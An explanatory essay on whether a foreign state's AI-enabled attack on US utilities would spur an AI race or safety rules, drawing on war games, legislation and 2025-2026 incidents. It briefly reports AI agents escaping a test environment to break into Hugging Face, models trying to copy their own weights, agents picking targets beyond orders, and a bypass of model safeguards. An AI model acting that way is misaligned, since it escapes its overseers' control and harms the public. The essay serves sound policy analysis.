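# Whether an AI-enabled attack by a foreign state would feed rivalry or concern about AI safety

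## What the question asks

An AI-enabled attack is a deliberate attack in which artificial intelligence does a substantial part of the work, such as finding software flaws, running an intrusion or guiding weapons. Alarm over a serious attack by a hostile state could increase rivalry, leading the victim to retaliate and try to build AI faster than the attacker. It could also increase concern about AI safety and lead the victim to seek rules and agreements that limit AI, whoever builds it. The answer matters to people who want such rules because some of them expect governments to act only after a disaster, and a disaster caused by a foreign state may not lead to those rules.

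In a hypothetical attack one January, a rival state's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction) break into the control systems of power and water companies in five American cities. Heating fails, pumps stop, and two treatment plants send out unsafe water before anyone notices. About two hundred people die over the following week, most of them old or in hospital. Ten days after the first blackout, the president goes on television and names the state responsible.

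No state is known to have done anything like this with AI. Sulmeyer, in *Artificial intelligence and the risk of strategic cyberattack*, observes that cyber operations have rarely had the broad, lasting effects that theorists and officials long predicted. Hackers who attacked American water systems in the summer of 2026 changed the water pressure in some towns, and officials told residents to boil water as a precaution, according to Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026). So the evidence about how a country would react to two hundred deaths has to come from smaller attacks, opinion research and other kinds of disaster.

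Water is a realistic enough target. In Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, suggested water or food as a likely target because both are poorly protected. He had in mind a group outside any government that loses control of its own agents. An attack ordered by a government would be very different, but in the first days the victims might be unable to tell which had happened.

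### Who did it, and what AI did

The president's speech is about attribution, the public naming of who carried out an attack. Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, describes official attribution as a government's disclosure, through official channels, of information that ties an operation to another state. What AI contributed to the attack is a separate finding, and a government can make either finding without the other.

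In April 2026, six American agencies issued a joint warning, the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Programmable logic controllers are the small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and turbines. The agencies named the attackers' country but did not mention AI. In August the NSA (2026) and other agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against controllers made by Siemens. They did not name the attackers, as The Record's *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* pointed out. Neither warning on its own gave readers both a reason to worry about AI and a country to be angry with or retaliate against.

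Naming a culprit within ten days would be quick. EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, which draws on a European database of cyber incidents, shows that most attributions come within four months of an attack's start, though some take 50 months or longer. Official statements and legal charges tend to come later than leaks or the attackers' own boasts. Official statements also usually include less evidence than an indictment or a security company's technical report, so the public would have to take a good deal on trust. Allies might not add much credibility, because joint statements by several states are exceptionally rare. Two hundred deaths would surely increase the pressure to name a culprit quickly, but they would not make the forensic work any easier. In the summer of 2026, officials only suspected Iran-backed hackers of the intrusions described in CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks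 on water systems*.

A confident accusation can still leave open who ordered the attack. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) sets out a framework with separate findings on which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and proof of one does not prove another. In the imagined case, investigators might trace the agents to machines under the rival's control and still not know which unit launched them or whether anyone senior gave the order. The rival's government could deny everything or blame a rogue officer. AI also makes it harder to identify attackers by their habits, as analysts often do, because AI agents can copy the habits of known state groups well enough to pass plausibly for them, as Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) showed in *Synthetic APTs*. But investigators can also look at the code, the rented servers and the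 timing, and intelligence agencies have sources that they don't publish.

The finding about AI could be harder to reach, because no single party holds all the evidence for it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a case in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could see the intrusion, and OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its own evaluation, but the link emerged only when the two investigations were brought together. To make such links quickly, the paper proposes that an investigator plant distinctive material where the agent will read it, then ask the company that hosts the model to search its logs for that material.

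The method works only when the agent relies on a model that a company hosts. A state preparing to kill people in five cities would have good reason to run a model on its own machines, where no outside company keeps logs. But states have not always been so careful. Suspected Chinese state hackers used Claude Code, a product of the American company Anthropic, in a 2025 espionage campaign, and Anthropic reported them. If the attackers in the imagined case did the same, the AI finding might arrive early, along with the awkward detail that the model was American.

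How much the AI decided for itself also matters. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, sorts an agent's actions by origin. The user may have ordered the action directly, the agent may have inferred it from a vague instruction or started it unprompted, or investigators may be unable to tell. Suppose the rival's officers told their agents to disrupt the power supply, and the agents chose the hospitals. Some people would call that an act of war, while others would see software that did more than its operators intended, which is much closer to what AI safety researchers worry about. Investigators might never be able to determine which it was, because even a complete record of what went into the model cannot guarantee a single explanation of what it did.

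AI's role in an attack may also be hard to see. Jen Easterly, who used to run the main US civilian cybersecurity agency, told Axios to expect "a quiet evolution of familiar tactics" rather than a dramatic new kind of attack. Experts who spoke to Axios about the utility hacks said that AI reduces the time and expertise hackers need to exploit existing weaknesses. A broken pump looks the same whether or not the hackers used AI. To show that AI mattered, someone has to argue that the attack would have been slower, smaller or impossible without it, which is hard to do in a public briefing.

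### Three kinds of response

A **rivalry response** is retaliation, an effort to weaken the rival's AI, or a call to build one's own AI faster. Export controls that keep advanced chips from the rival are an example. Sanctions on individual hackers are a smaller one, and people can support them without having a view about AI. In August 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned at least six men whom it accused of hacking for Iran's intelligence ministry since 2023 (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack*).

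A **safety response** is support for limits on AI itself, at home or by international agreement, whoever builds it. Support for a law requiring developers to test powerful models before release would count. Such support can follow an attack by a foreign state. After Anthropic disclosed the 2025 espionage campaign, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, demanded that AI regulation become "a national priority", according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). This was one senator's social media post, so it shows that the reaction exists but not how common it would be.

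A **defensive response** consists of spending and rules that protect targets without limiting AI development or striking at the rival. Minimum cybersecurity standards for water utilities are the clearest example. Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, reported that the water attacks were producing calls for such standards, more money and more intelligence sharing. In October, Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky proposed a federal plan in an op-ed, *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), which called for stronger defences at large utilities and hands-on help for small ones. The title question leaves this response out, although it may be the easiest one to agree on, because people can support it without deciding whether the rival or the technology is the real problem.

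A useful test of whether a limit on AI reflects safety concern or rivalry is whether it would also bind the country's own developers. A ban on the rival's AI models in government offices would not, so it counts as rivalry. Defensive measures can also involve faster AI development. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, includes incentives for companies to keep developing AI that detects intrusions. A modest programme of that kind counts as defence because it protects targets, but a crash programme to build the most capable AI in the world is a rivalry response, even if its stated reason is cyber defence.

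All three can happen at once. Congress could pass a single bill that tightens export controls on chips and makes American companies test their models, with some members voting for it to slow the rival and others to slow everyone. A president could order a strike on the rival's hacking units and, in the same speech, offer a treaty that keeps AI agents out of civilian power and water systems. The direct conflict is between building faster and accepting limits, which is narrower than the words "rivalry" and "safety" suggest. For example, compulsory tests that can delay a new model by six months conflict with a race to release it first.

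### Feelings, wishes and decisions

Much confusion comes from treating public alarm as if it were a policy. A woman in one of the five cities might come out of that January more frightened of AI than ever, yet want her own country to build stronger AI at once because the enemy plainly has it. In a poll, her fear would show up as growing concern about AI and her wishes as support for a race. Fear of the rival and fear of the technology can also rise together, and a survey that makes people choose between them won't show this.

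What governments do can also differ from what the public wants. Under President Biden, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to make water utilities adopt basic cybersecurity measures, but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court, Axios reported. Officials had been warning about the danger for years. So a poll that finds majority support for AI testing after an attack is evidence of what people want, but weaker evidence of what Congress would pass. Governments also sometimes adopt measures in a crisis that hardly anyone outside the government had asked for.

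Several terms from political science, and one from the AI safety debate, describe parts of this process.

A *rally effect* is a sudden rise in support for a country's leader during an international crisis. It would probably give the president in the imagined case more freedom for a while, but it would not determine whether the president used that freedom for air strikes, a treaty or both.

A *focusing event* is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. If a foreign state used AI to cause a blackout, the same event could draw attention to rivalry with that state, to AI or to ageing equipment such as pumps.

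*Securitisation* means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. It works only if an audience accepts the claim. A politician can say that the rival's AI threatens the nation or that AI threatens everyone, and the two claims justify nearly opposite measures. Officially accusing a state of an attack is also part of how the threat is presented. The Council on Foreign Relations essay *Why do states publicly attribute cyber intrusions* raises the worry that public attribution gives citizens a skewed picture of cyber conflict and may deepen hostility towards particular countries.

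In the AI safety debate, a *warning shot* is a harmful event short of catastrophe that could prompt action against a larger danger from AI. For many people, that larger danger is an AI system escaping human control. An attack in which AI did what a government told it to do would be an imperfect warning of that danger, and rules adopted in response might deal only with misuse.

### The comparison with 9/11

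The attacks of 11 September 2001 are the obvious precedent. Hijackers used airliners as weapons, and the United States went to war in Afghanistan and tightened security at airports and in cockpits. No serious movement arose to stop companies building airliners. If AI's role in an attack is like that of the airliners, it is easy to forecast that the country attacked will strike back, water plants will improve their security, and AI companies will carry on, perhaps with more government money than before.

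The comparison has an obvious weakness. People knew what an airliner was for, and most had flown in one without harm. AI is newer, its own makers warn about it, and an attack could seem to confirm fears that many people already had. People disagree about how much this difference matters, and that disagreement depends on several narrower ones.

The most basic question is whether people would direct their anger at the state that ordered the attack, the technology that carried it out, or the companies that built the technology. Fear may make the public want its own country to win the AI race, or want the race to stop. Governments face a version of the same choice, known as the *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. The cyberattacks of 2025 and 2026 offer some real reactions to study, although people disagree about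 how well reactions to small disruptions can predict the response to mass death. Much may also depend on which policies officials and campaigners have already drafted when the attack comes, since governments in a hurry tend to use existing proposals. The hardest disagreement is about whether a government could agree to international limits on AI with the state it has just accused of killing its citizens.

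## The case that an attack would feed rivalry

Some of the people who most want governments to halt advanced AI development doubt that a disaster would lead to a halt. They think an attack by a foreign state would be an especially poor warning about the dangers of AI, because it would make the public angry at that state and give them a reason to want more AI.

They start with the conditions a warning shot must meet to produce limits on AI. The event has to happen while governments still have time to act. It has to be vivid and sudden enough for people to notice, and surprising enough to make them reconsider their beliefs. People have to think that AI caused the harm, whether or not it did. They also have to turn against further AI development rather than become keener on it. And somebody needs to have a workable policy ready, with advocates who can get a hearing.

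The imagined January attack would easily be vivid enough. A cyberattack seems to be vivid because it disrupts daily life, more than because the hacking is clever. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States, and the company shut the pipeline down. The hackers never touched the pipeline's controls, but drivers queued to panic-buy petrol. The hackers who cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015 did something technically harder, but the lights came back within hours and the attack made little lasting impression outside the security world.

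An attack is less certain to surprise people, since experts and film-makers have been describing attacks like this for years. A series of smaller but steadily worsening attacks could also get people used to them, although two hundred deaths would probably still shock people. Investigators might struggle to prove what AI did, but much of the public would assume it was involved.

For an attack to feed concern about AI safety rather than rivalry, it would have to turn people against AI development. Of the conditions for that outcome, this is the most likely to fail, because frightened people may still want better AI for their own country.

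### The enemy draws the anger

Once the president has named the state responsible, Americans have an obvious target for their anger. A rival would be most likely to attack power and water systems during a larger confrontation, when many Americans might already see it as an enemy. They would then blame the state that ordered the attack, when they might otherwise have blamed the technology or its makers.

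The best evidence that an attack would feed rivalry comes from exercises at RAND, an American research organisation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which about fifty people, roughly a third of them current or former officials and the rest analysts, played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, robots, power and water systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. Participants said that if China had done it, it was an act of war, and the United States should respond assertively enough to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent had done it, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading, but they did not think the United States could pursue both responses.

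In the exercises, the same deaths led to opposite policies towards China, depending on the culprit. The exercises fit the imagined attack closely, but they are limited as a forecast. People playing security advisers will naturally think about adversaries, and voters or mayors might have talked about something else. The response participants had in mind for China was also military. Mobilising for a conflict over Taiwan is a rivalry response, but it doesn't require anyone to build AI faster.

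Anger at the enemy also depends on identifying the enemy soon. If attribution took months, people would have that time to blame the water company, the government or AI. Even once the enemy is known, someone can hate the state that ordered the attack and also want to know why an AI company sold it the tools. Experiments on anger can partly test whether people react this way.

### The weapon looks worth having

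A successful attack also shows other states that a weapon works, which can make them want it. The German army released chlorine gas at Ypres in April 1915. The British were outraged, but by September they were using gas of their own at Loos.

Military AI also appeals to countries because it can keep their own soldiers alive. Ukraine presents its ground robots as a way to lose machines instead of people, and its General Staff credits them with cutting casualties by up to 30 percent. Families who hear that are more likely to ask for robots than for a treaty against them. Officers who see a rival match their own AI would probably want to get ahead again.

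The Pentagon already wants to move quickly on AI, and its officials could easily present an attack as a reason to go faster. In a January 2026 memo, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, wrote that "speed wins" and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. In the same strategy, the Department of War (2026) gave each military department 30 days to pick at least three projects to follow close behind the Pentagon's leading AI projects. Hegseth was setting general policy, not responding to a particular attack.

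But the kind of AI used to attack a water system would not necessarily help to defend one. A water company under attack needs software patches, spare parts and staff who can run the plant by hand. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of two House committees played the US government during a crisis over Taiwan, while an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine played the Chinese government. The agent disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days, then targeted the software that schedules cargo. Afterwards the organisers recommended broadly similar measures, including better sharing of threat information, longer-lasting cybersecurity grants for states and cities, and manual procedures for when systems fail. They also wanted more war games with AI agents, but did not recommend a crash programme to build stronger models.

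This is decent evidence that security experts do not automatically favour faster AI development. It is weaker evidence about politicians, because players in the game could only choose where to put their defences and did not have the option of racing.

### Slowing down looks like surrender

Suppose a senator responds to the January attack by proposing a six-month testing period for powerful new models. Opponents would ask why American companies should wait while the state that has just killed two hundred Americans keeps developing its own. The objection is persuasive and takes a few minutes to answer properly, which would put the senator at a serious disadvantage on television.

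People already make versions of this argument. Lee (2026) reports in *Dark models* that opponents of a voluntary slowdown fear its effect on competition with China. Many of them also believe that China would race regardless of what the United States did, a claim that *Counter considerations on AI arms races* describes as common. If they are right, the United States would give up a lead by slowing down and get nothing in return. An attack would seem to support their view, since a government willing to poison another country's water seems unlikely to keep a promise about AI.

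This reasoning has a gap, because a government can be aggressive and still not want a race that it might lose or that might produce AI it can't control. Many possible limits would also slow AI development only a little. Checking who is renting large amounts of computing power, or testing whether a model will help a stranger break into a power station, need not delay it by six months.

The charge that stricter rules for American developers amount to surrender would be weakest if the attackers had used an American model, as the suspected Chinese hackers did in 2025. The rules would then help keep a weapon from the enemy, so a senator could defend them on national security grounds and probably win over some colleagues who have no interest in AI safety. That defence would be much harder to make if the rival had built and run its own model.

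### A crisis leaves little room for AI policy

In the weeks after the speech, the president and Congress would be dealing with possible military action, frightened allies, damaged utilities and perhaps a second attack. The RAND participants said they would respond more aggressively if they were unsure whether more attacks were coming. Few leaders in that position would have time for the details of how companies should test AI models.

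Politicians distracted by the crisis would probably not set new limits on AI for a while, but they would be no more likely to pass a vast AI programme than a safety law. Companies would carry on at whatever pace they had already chosen. So the crisis, which some people cite as a reason to expect rivalry, is a reason to expect little change.

The prediction that legislators would neglect AI safety depends on the crisis lasting. A stand-off over Taiwan could occupy them for a year, but a few weeks of sanctions and air strikes would leave time for hearings and a bill. Legislators also sometimes pursue defence and regulation together. In November 2026, after nationwide technology, bank and flight outages, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the director of national intelligence asking for both defensive AI tools and regulation of autonomous agents (Cirrone,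 2026, *US cyber defenses 'not keeping pace' with AI-enabled threats*). However, they were only two senators, and they were not writing during a war scare.

### Companies offer stronger AI as the defence

AI companies could use an attack to argue for faster development. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines what they might say after a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon. They would argue that the problem was AI in the wrong hands, so governments must let them hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could say that a more intelligent model would have recognised the trick. The page, whose writers want superintelligence banned, concedes that this forecast may be too cynical.

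When Anthropic disclosed the 2025 espionage campaign, it asked why anyone should keep developing models that hackers can use in this way, and answered that the same abilities make the models crucial for cyber defence. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have since warned in an open letter of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*).

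The companies are right that an AI system that can find a flaw in a water plant's software can help the plant's owner fix it before an attacker exploits it. But this justifies building *stronger* AI only if finding flaws is the main bottleneck, and often it isn't. Cantwell and Rounds pointed out that testing and installing a fix across connected systems can take weeks or months, according to Greig and Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*. A small town with one part-time technician would benefit more from another technician than from a more capable model.

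Attackers can also repurpose defensive tools. In December 2026, American officials told the New York Times that China-linked hackers had probably used an AI tool called Artex against an FBI database. Artex was a defensive tool that someone had adapted for attack, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026).

The companies' answer would probably persuade many people after a first attack. It would be much less convincing after a third or fourth, with defensive AI in place and attacks still cutting off the water. Even people who expect an attack to feed rivalry accept that the public might eventually stop believing that AI can protect it from such attacks.

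### When security overrides everything else

A broader version of the case rests on securitisation. When a government persuades people that the nation's survival is at stake, it can often push other concerns aside, as the American government did with civil liberties during the war on terror. Many voters dislike AI for ordinary reasons such as lost jobs, deepfakes, privacy and their children's safety, and together they might form a coalition large enough to slow it down. If the January attack convinced Americans that their survival depended on beating the rival, those objections could start to look petty, or even disloyal.

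Knowing that AI is dangerous may not prevent rivalry. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, took the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously and still urged the United States to speed up to stay ahead of China. Nuclear weapons are an older example. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Both superpowers understood how destructive the bomb was, but neither trusted the other enough to make the plan work.

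American politicians already talk about AI as a race. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, has called winning it "non-negotiable". So far, though, most of this talk has been about technological and economic leadership. Politicians in Washington still argue over whether to sell chips to China, which suggests that not all of them believe national survival depends on the answer. An attack that killed two hundred people might make the race much more like a wartime one.

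People who make this argument admit that COVID is a difficult case for it. Governments presented the virus as an emergency that justified exceptional measures, but this failed in parts of the United States because people cared more about the economic cost. More than a million Americans died, so even an enormous death toll does not guarantee that people will accept a security argument.

COVID is an imperfect comparison. Under lockdowns, people had to close their shops and stay away from their relatives, whereas a faster AI programme would at first require very little of most voters. The virus also had no president or army for people to hate. Both differences suggest that securitisation would be easier after an attack by a foreign state. But security reasoning doesn't always favour building more. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, even though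 each had thousands of nuclear weapons pointed at the other.

### Why some people want to build faster

Everything so far has been a forecast, made largely by people who dread it. Others think that speeding up would be the right response.

Katie Pavlich, a visiting fellow at the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, published *China Just Escalated Its AI War Against America* (2025) a week after Anthropic's 2025 disclosure of the hacking campaign. She called for the United States to "dominate the space immediately" and for a "purely offensive plan" against the use of AI as a weapon, arguing that a defensive plan starts to work only when the intruder is already inside. She also feared that China could hold American civilians hostage in a crisis by threatening their water and power. She described the campaign as an attempt to cripple essential systems, although Anthropic had called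 it espionage. Her column proposed no limits on American AI, even though the hackers had used an American product.

Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, made a more measured version of this argument in a statement to the Senate that was not a reaction to any attack. She argued that nobody can stop AI progress, because the mathematics and the people with the skills to use it are everywhere. She also argued that China would become much more dangerous to American networks and infrastructure if it moved ahead, so the Pentagon should "accelerate—not slow" its adoption of responsible AI. This goal is narrower than it may sound, because the armed forces could adopt existing AI much faster without any company training a more powerful model.

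Deterrence is another reason an attack would feed rivalry. A rival may decide not to attack if it expects retaliation in kind, and a country that falls far behind in AI might lose the ability to retaliate through computer networks. But the United States could also retaliate with sanctions or missiles, so the need to deter is a strong argument for some kind of retaliation but a weaker one for developing AI faster. The argument for faster AI would be stronger if the rival could use AI to secure its own networks while finding holes in everyone else's.

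The most serious argument is about who gets the most powerful AI first. Aschenbrenner and others fear that an authoritarian government with a decisive lead could dominate the world and never have to give up power. An attack that killed civilians would make people much more likely to share that fear. People who hold this view can also care a great deal about safety. They reason that only a country with a comfortable lead can stop for some months to fix a dangerous model without being overtaken.

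That works only if the leader actually stops, and if the race to gain the lead doesn't cause the disaster first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence defeats itself for similar reasons. The January attack would not settle the matter. It wouldn't even show that the United States was behind in AI, because a country with the best AI in the world can still lose its water supply if nobody has changed the password on a pump.

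## The case that an attack would strengthen support for safety rules

The January attack could also push the country towards limits on AI, and people expect this for different reasons. Some think the deaths would make Americans more afraid of AI itself, however much they also hated the state responsible. Others think hatred of that state might be enough, because a government that fears what a rival could do with powerful AI has good reason to test American models, protect them from theft and restrict who can use them.

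A country's reason for supporting safety rules would affect what the rules covered. A country that feared AI itself would want proof that its own models were under control, while one that feared its rival might be satisfied once the rival could no longer get those models.

### Fear of AI alongside anger at the enemy

The agents in the January attack would be working for a foreign government, but criminals could use similar ones, and agents can do damage without anyone telling them to. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was supposed to be taking a test. A senator could cite that American example to argue that AI is dangerous in anyone's hands.

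Some members of Congress already treat AI misuse, loss of control and threats to national security as one problem. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, listed all three together in his press release announcing a House caucus on AI safety in November 2026, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). Seven of the 26 founding members were Republicans. The caucus plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials before lawmakers soon after an AI incident, which could matter in the weeks when people are still deciding what an attack meant. But the founding members are a small share of the House, and the caucus wants "targeted" measures that don't interfere with innovation.

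Hostility to China doesn't seem to stop politicians from worrying about American AI. In 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, co-sponsored a bill to put a firewall between adversaries' AI and American tools. According to The Washington Times (2025), he said at a hearing that whether AI is American or Chinese, "it should not be released until we know it's safe". *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects similar remarks by politicians of both parties from the summer of 2025. One politician asked whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could leave the world facing an AI that answered to nobody.

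They all spoke before anyone's heating had failed. After two hundred deaths the anger would be far greater, and the players in RAND's exercises wanted to work with China only when a rogue AI was to blame. This is the main reason to doubt that fear of AI would grow into a safety response. But a legislator who hates the enemy can still vote for a testing law. Fear of AI only needs to be strong enough to win a few more votes for a bill that already has some.

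### Leaders with their own lives at stake

Some people who worry about AI think governments could act before any disaster, because politicians want to stay alive. Politicians could put off factory safety laws until after a fire, as with most disasters, because they were not personally in danger. But an AI that escaped human control might kill everyone, including politicians, and there might be no smaller disaster first. Leaders who understood this would treat AI as seriously as a possible war with a major power.

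If so, support for limits doesn't depend on an attack. Concern about AI has grown quickly since the start of 2026, and job losses or lesser incidents could produce enough pressure. An attack might still speed this up, because most people are slower to fear an abstract forecast than a cold house and tap water they don't trust.

Still, a blackout is far less severe than human extinction. Two hundred deaths would not make a president fear for his own life, especially if the agents had only done what they were instructed to do.

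Leaders who did grasp the danger might also respond by racing. The British and American governments took the atomic bomb seriously years before anyone had detonated one, and people who think governments can act early often cite this example. But both governments responded by building the bomb, largely for fear that Germany would build it first, and the Baruch Plan to control it afterwards failed. This history gives little reason to expect restraint from governments that recognise a danger early.

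A decent reply is that leaders would have no reason to want a superintelligence before the enemy did if they believed that nobody could control it. A government that built an atomic bomb, by contrast, could be fairly sure of deciding when to use it. Leaders would not learn from an attack alone that a superintelligence could not be controlled, but an attack might get them to listen to someone who could explain this.

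### The Iraq war as a precedent

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draws some hope from the Iraq war. After 9/11 the United States overthrew a government that had little to do with the attacks, because some American officials already wanted to overthrow it and the attacks gave them an excuse. Politicians might likewise use a minor disaster, caused by a fairly stupid AI, to ban superintelligence. The disaster would not even have to be good evidence about superintelligence. But people in governments around the world would have to want the ban beforehand and be ready to push for it.

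This is a good argument for preparing, but it applies to every side. Officials who want faster military AI are also prepared, and they already work at the Pentagon. The officials who wanted the Iraq war also had an easier task in one respect, because they only had to redirect public anger from one foreign enemy to another. Redirecting it towards AI companies in California would be harder, unless the attackers had used one of those companies' models.

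The book doesn't recommend waiting for a disaster, and it argues that people probably wouldn't respond well to one. It predicts that any AI capable of killing everyone would succeed at the first attempt. A disaster that people survive would therefore almost certainly involve a much weaker AI, and AI companies could use the disaster to argue for building stronger models faster.

Their example of a wasted warning is COVID. Before the pandemic, some biosecurity experts already worried about laboratory leaks, and especially about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or more infectious. COVID then killed millions of people, and scientists could not agree on whether it had come from a laboratory. The writers thought that even a remote chance that it had should have been enough to ban the riskiest work, which few researchers do and which, in their view, has brought little benefit.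 As of August 2025, the research was continuing largely unhindered around the world, although the American government seemed inclined to stop funding it. The writers suspected that a ban had become harder to get because the subject was now partisan.

The COVID example gives reason to doubt that the January attack would lead to limits on AI. Investigators might argue for years over how much the agents had contributed, and AI safety could become a cause that one party supports and the other mocks. The essayist Gwern calls the usual idea of a warning shot "viciously circular", because people will count an event as a warning only if it convinces them. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, by a supporter of AI safety, similarly argues that regulation "cannot be written in blood alone".

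One of the book's doubts is less convincing now, however. In 2025 the book could fairly describe the world as shrugging off signs of trouble in AI models. But by December 2026 Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI before it, all of which would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Only one had a Republican sponsor. Even so, a legislator who wanted to use an attack to limit AI could now start from an existing bill.

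### When fear of the rival produces the rules

A government might support safety rules without any of this persuasion. Even one that cares only about beating its rival may want to control American AI if the rival could steal or use it. This happened in 2026 without a deadly attack.

In April, Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws in software. The announcement alarmed officials enough for the White House to reverse course and support some testing, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). President Trump signed the resulting executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the NSA director decides which models are good enough at hacking to need special treatment. Developers may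 then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create compulsory licences. Its stated aims include protecting American technology from theft by adversaries and enhancing the country's "global AI dominance".

Ten days later the government moved from requests to an order. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. He feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use them, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Mills (2026) explains in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from everyone else at short notice, so it withdrew both models worldwide.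 Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the government gave the order in a secret letter, and that lawyers had not settled whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export.

Lutnick soon withdrew the restrictions, on 30 June, after officials reviewed "diversion risks", the chance that the models would end up in the wrong hands, as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards for releasing the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

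The possibility of misuse alone took two leading American models off the market for more than two weeks, so an attack that killed two hundred people could probably do more. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, had already complained in the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that the voluntary scheme "lacks real teeth". In September he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. As Mills describes it, the bill would make developers let the NSA examine their most powerful models before release, to see whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. After the January attack, its sponsors would need to change very little in the bill.

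### Which rules would also make American AI safer

A rule that Congress passes out of fear of a rival can also protect people from their own country's AI, but some rules would do this much better than others.

Compulsory testing would help a good deal. A model that can break into a power station for a foreign spy could also do it on its own initiative, so testing for hacking skill is useful against both. But the NSA would mostly learn what a model could do, not whether it would do it against its makers' wishes. Gottheimer's bill also applies only before release, and a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. For that reason, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate in September to require independent evaluation before companies use a model internally as well as before they release it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the coalition's letter,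 which cited national security and AI models that had escaped human oversight.

Guarding a model's weights against foreign spies might also stop the model from escaping. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's permission. In 2025 Gottheimer and three colleagues proposed that the NSA write a security playbook to protect advanced AI from foreign adversaries (*Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, 2025). The AI researcher David Krueger has pointed out that in experiments, AI models have often tried to copy out their own weights. A limit on how much data can leave a company's computers works just as well against a model doing this as against a spy.

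But security that keeps out strangers may be weak against a company's own AI agents, which can have passwords and permissions that foreign hackers would want. A model can also do harm without its weights being moved, so the Hugging Face break-in is alarming even if the model's weights never left OpenAI.

Limits on release give the least protection of the three against a country's own AI. They reduce the number of people who can misuse a model and may give utilities time to fix the flaws it can find. But the company can still use the model, including to build a more powerful one. Lutnick's letter restricted who could use Mythos and Fable but did not limit how capable Anthropic's next model could be.

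Some other proposals would only hinder the rival. Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, have a bill to get cloud companies to check who is renting advanced chips, so that Chinese developers can't use them remotely (*Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole*, 2026). Another bill would have the government's standards agency write guidance against foreign distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese models off federal computers. None of these would make an American model safer, though identity checks might conceivably catch an escaped AI trying to rent a computer under a false name.

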